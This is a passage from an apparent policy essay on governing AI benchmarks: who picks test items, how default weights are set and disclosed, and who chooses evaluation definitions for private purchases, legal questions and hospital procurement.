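Whoever selects the items would still have a lot of power. No weighting would help a company that writes code in Go if the pool had almost no Go problems. Users should therefore be able to propose new items, and the organisers should publish what the pool leaves out. They would also have to balance openness against leaks, for example by publishing older items and keeping newer ones secret for scoring.

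Most users would probably never change the weights, so the default would become the standard. The organisers should explain how they chose it and show how the ranking changes under a few alternatives. A seller who advertises a score based on its own weights should have to show the default score next to it. Sellers could still choose flattering definitions, but customers would see how much the choice changed the score.

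Users can choose their own weights for a private purchase if they would bear most of the harm from a mistake. When the question is whether a law applies, an accountable public body, not the user, should choose the definition in advance and hear objections, much as the Commission does under the AI Act. Many decisions fall between these cases. A hospital buys a model for its own use, for example, but its patients bear much of the risk. It should therefore publish the definition and weights it used early enough for patients and doctors to object before it signs the contract.
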